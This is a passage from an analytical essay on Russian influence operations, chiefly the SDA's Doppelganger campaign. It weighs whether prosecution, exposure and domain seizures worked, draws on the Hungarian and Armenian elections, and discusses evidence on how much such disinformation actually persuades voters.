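Garrett Hinck and Tim Maurer argue in *Persistent Enforcement* (2020) that deterrence is too narrow a test, because charges can also support sanctions, diplomacy and technical defence. They may be right, but a broader test makes failure harder to recognise. The Internet Research Agency case is more direct evidence of whether charges deter influence operations. Eight months after indicting its staff, prosecutors described the same project trying to influence the 2018 midterms, with a proposed budget of more than $10 million for the first half of that year.

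### Whether exposure helped the SDA

Thomas Rid thinks publicity may have made the SDA stronger. In August 2024 an anonymous source gave journalists about 3,000 of the firm's files. Rid analysed them in a Foreign Affairs essay, *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*, and discussed them in a podcast, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024).

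He argues that the SDA, as a contractor, needs to impress the Kremlin officials who pay it more than it needs to persuade German or American readers. It has little direct evidence of persuasion to show them, because its engagement figures are weak and nobody can easily show that a comment changed a vote, so it uses alarmed Western coverage instead. One spreadsheet in the leak lists 163 press reports about the firm's work. In some reports to its client, the firm boasts about being exposed before it describes what its staff did. The first sentence of a promotional video for the Presidential Administration mentions the name "Doppelganger", which Western researchers had invented.

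The clippings folder that Lyndell found in a later leak fits this account. So does *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a report for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency by two Lund University researchers who studied more than 3,000 leaked documents. They conclude that some Western analysts overestimated the campaign's impact, that countermeasures did not have the intended effects, and that the SDA used those countermeasures to strengthen its own position. These conclusions are more credible because they are awkward for an agency whose job is to counter such operations.

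Still, the files show what the SDA told the Kremlin, not whether the Kremlin believed it. Proving that exposure brought in money would require comparing the firm's funding before and after the coverage, and Moscow had other reasons to keep paying during a war. The 2024 leak also predates the September seizures, so it cannot show how the Kremlin reacted to the loss of 32 domains and the publication in English of minutes from its meetings.

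Rid does not oppose exposure. He thinks that both saying too little about an operation and exaggerating it help the operation, and that some operations deserve specialists' attention but not a front page. He distinguishes raising alarm about an operation's power from releasing details that let others act, and he praises the Justice Department for releasing such details. He also says that "taking away infrastructure works". DFRLab's discovery of twelve replacement sites, published a week before the podcast, suggests that he was too optimistic, at least about domains.

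*War Without End*, by the American think tank CEPA, argues that the organisers of Russia's covert operations in general can present exposure as proof of their reach, but that exposure can also compromise networks and strengthen defences. Published details have helped others act against Doppelganger. Hosting companies dropped it after Qurium named them, and EU ministers now make the same allegation about Sergei Kiriyenko's role that American prosecutors first made in 2024. Platforms have acted less consistently. Nazari found that a few IP addresses lay behind many of the links on X, which should have made the links easy to block, but saw no sign that X had acted on an earlier report about the same accounts.

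The best case for warning voters comes from Hungary. Experts and journalists described the likely Russian methods before the election, and the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, told supporters which smears to expect. He won a two-thirds majority. Ágnes Urbán, a media researcher quoted in *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* (Teczár, 2026), thinks the early warnings gave Hungarians "surprisingly strong immunity". In a survey that March, most voters named Russia, not the EU, as the main foreign threat to the election, and "Russians go home" became an opposition slogan.

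It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the warnings. The fact-checkers at Lakmusz, who conducted the interview, found that the Russian fakes they examined had not spread widely, but the fakes might have failed without the warnings. Experts cited by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory attributed at least 90% of the campaign's disinformation to domestic sources. Meta and Google had stopped carrying political advertisements, the favourite tool of Orbán's party. Voters were also tired of his message about the war. *Orbán's Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* (Demeny and Krekó, 2026) reports that the share of Hungarians who saw a threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. The warnings came from experts, reporters and intelligence leaks, not from a court or a sanctions list, so the case is stronger evidence for exposing influence operations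 than for taking legal action against them.

### How much harm was at stake

Failing to stop these operations matters less if they persuade almost nobody. Doppelganger's comments seem to get very little attention. A two-sentence comment from a stranger also gives readers little reason to change their minds, so the comments probably have little effect on settled opinions.

Eady and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about an earlier operation. They matched an American survey with the Twitter accounts that respondents followed in 2016 to see who had been shown posts by the Internet Research Agency. One per cent of users, mostly committed Republicans, accounted for 70% of the exposure. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

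That study covered posts by fake Twitter accounts, so it does not show what effect a fake news site has. Cloned newspaper sites carry invented stories under a trusted name to make them believable. A reader who would reject a stranger's argument against helping Ukraine might still accept a false report about Ukrainian corruption if it seemed to come from Der Spiegel. However, few people seem to have found such reports.

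A last-minute deepfake is also different because it makes a new accusation about a person, on which voters have no settled view, and only has to be believed until the polls close. A survey that asks people the same questions months apart could miss an effect that lasts two days. A single fake can also spread much further than most of these operations' output. *Armenian election campaign features rampant Russian disinformation* reports that one AI-generated video about Pashinyan drew 223,000 views. Armenia has about three million people, though some of the viewers were probably abroad. The arithmetic on the Slovak clip suggests that even wide circulation need not change a result, and Pashinyan won. CheckFirst's *Noise without effect* (2026) judges that the Armenian campaign had no effect. But *Armenia's Election*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes Pashinyan's mandate as weakened,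 and nobody has measured whether the false stories contributed to that.

Some of the harm does not depend on votes. Talarico's former pupil appeared in a fabricated accusation of sexual assault, and Doppelganger attached real reporters' names and reputations to propaganda. There may also be slower effects. After another leak of SDA files in May 2026, Pamment told VSquare that the firm was trying to create conflict between groups and that its plans showed "a pattern of reckless escalation". An analyst at Hybrid CoE, a centre in Helsinki that advises EU and NATO governments, said the consequences might take years to become fully visible. By then it would be very hard to separate them from the effects of other causes of division in a country.
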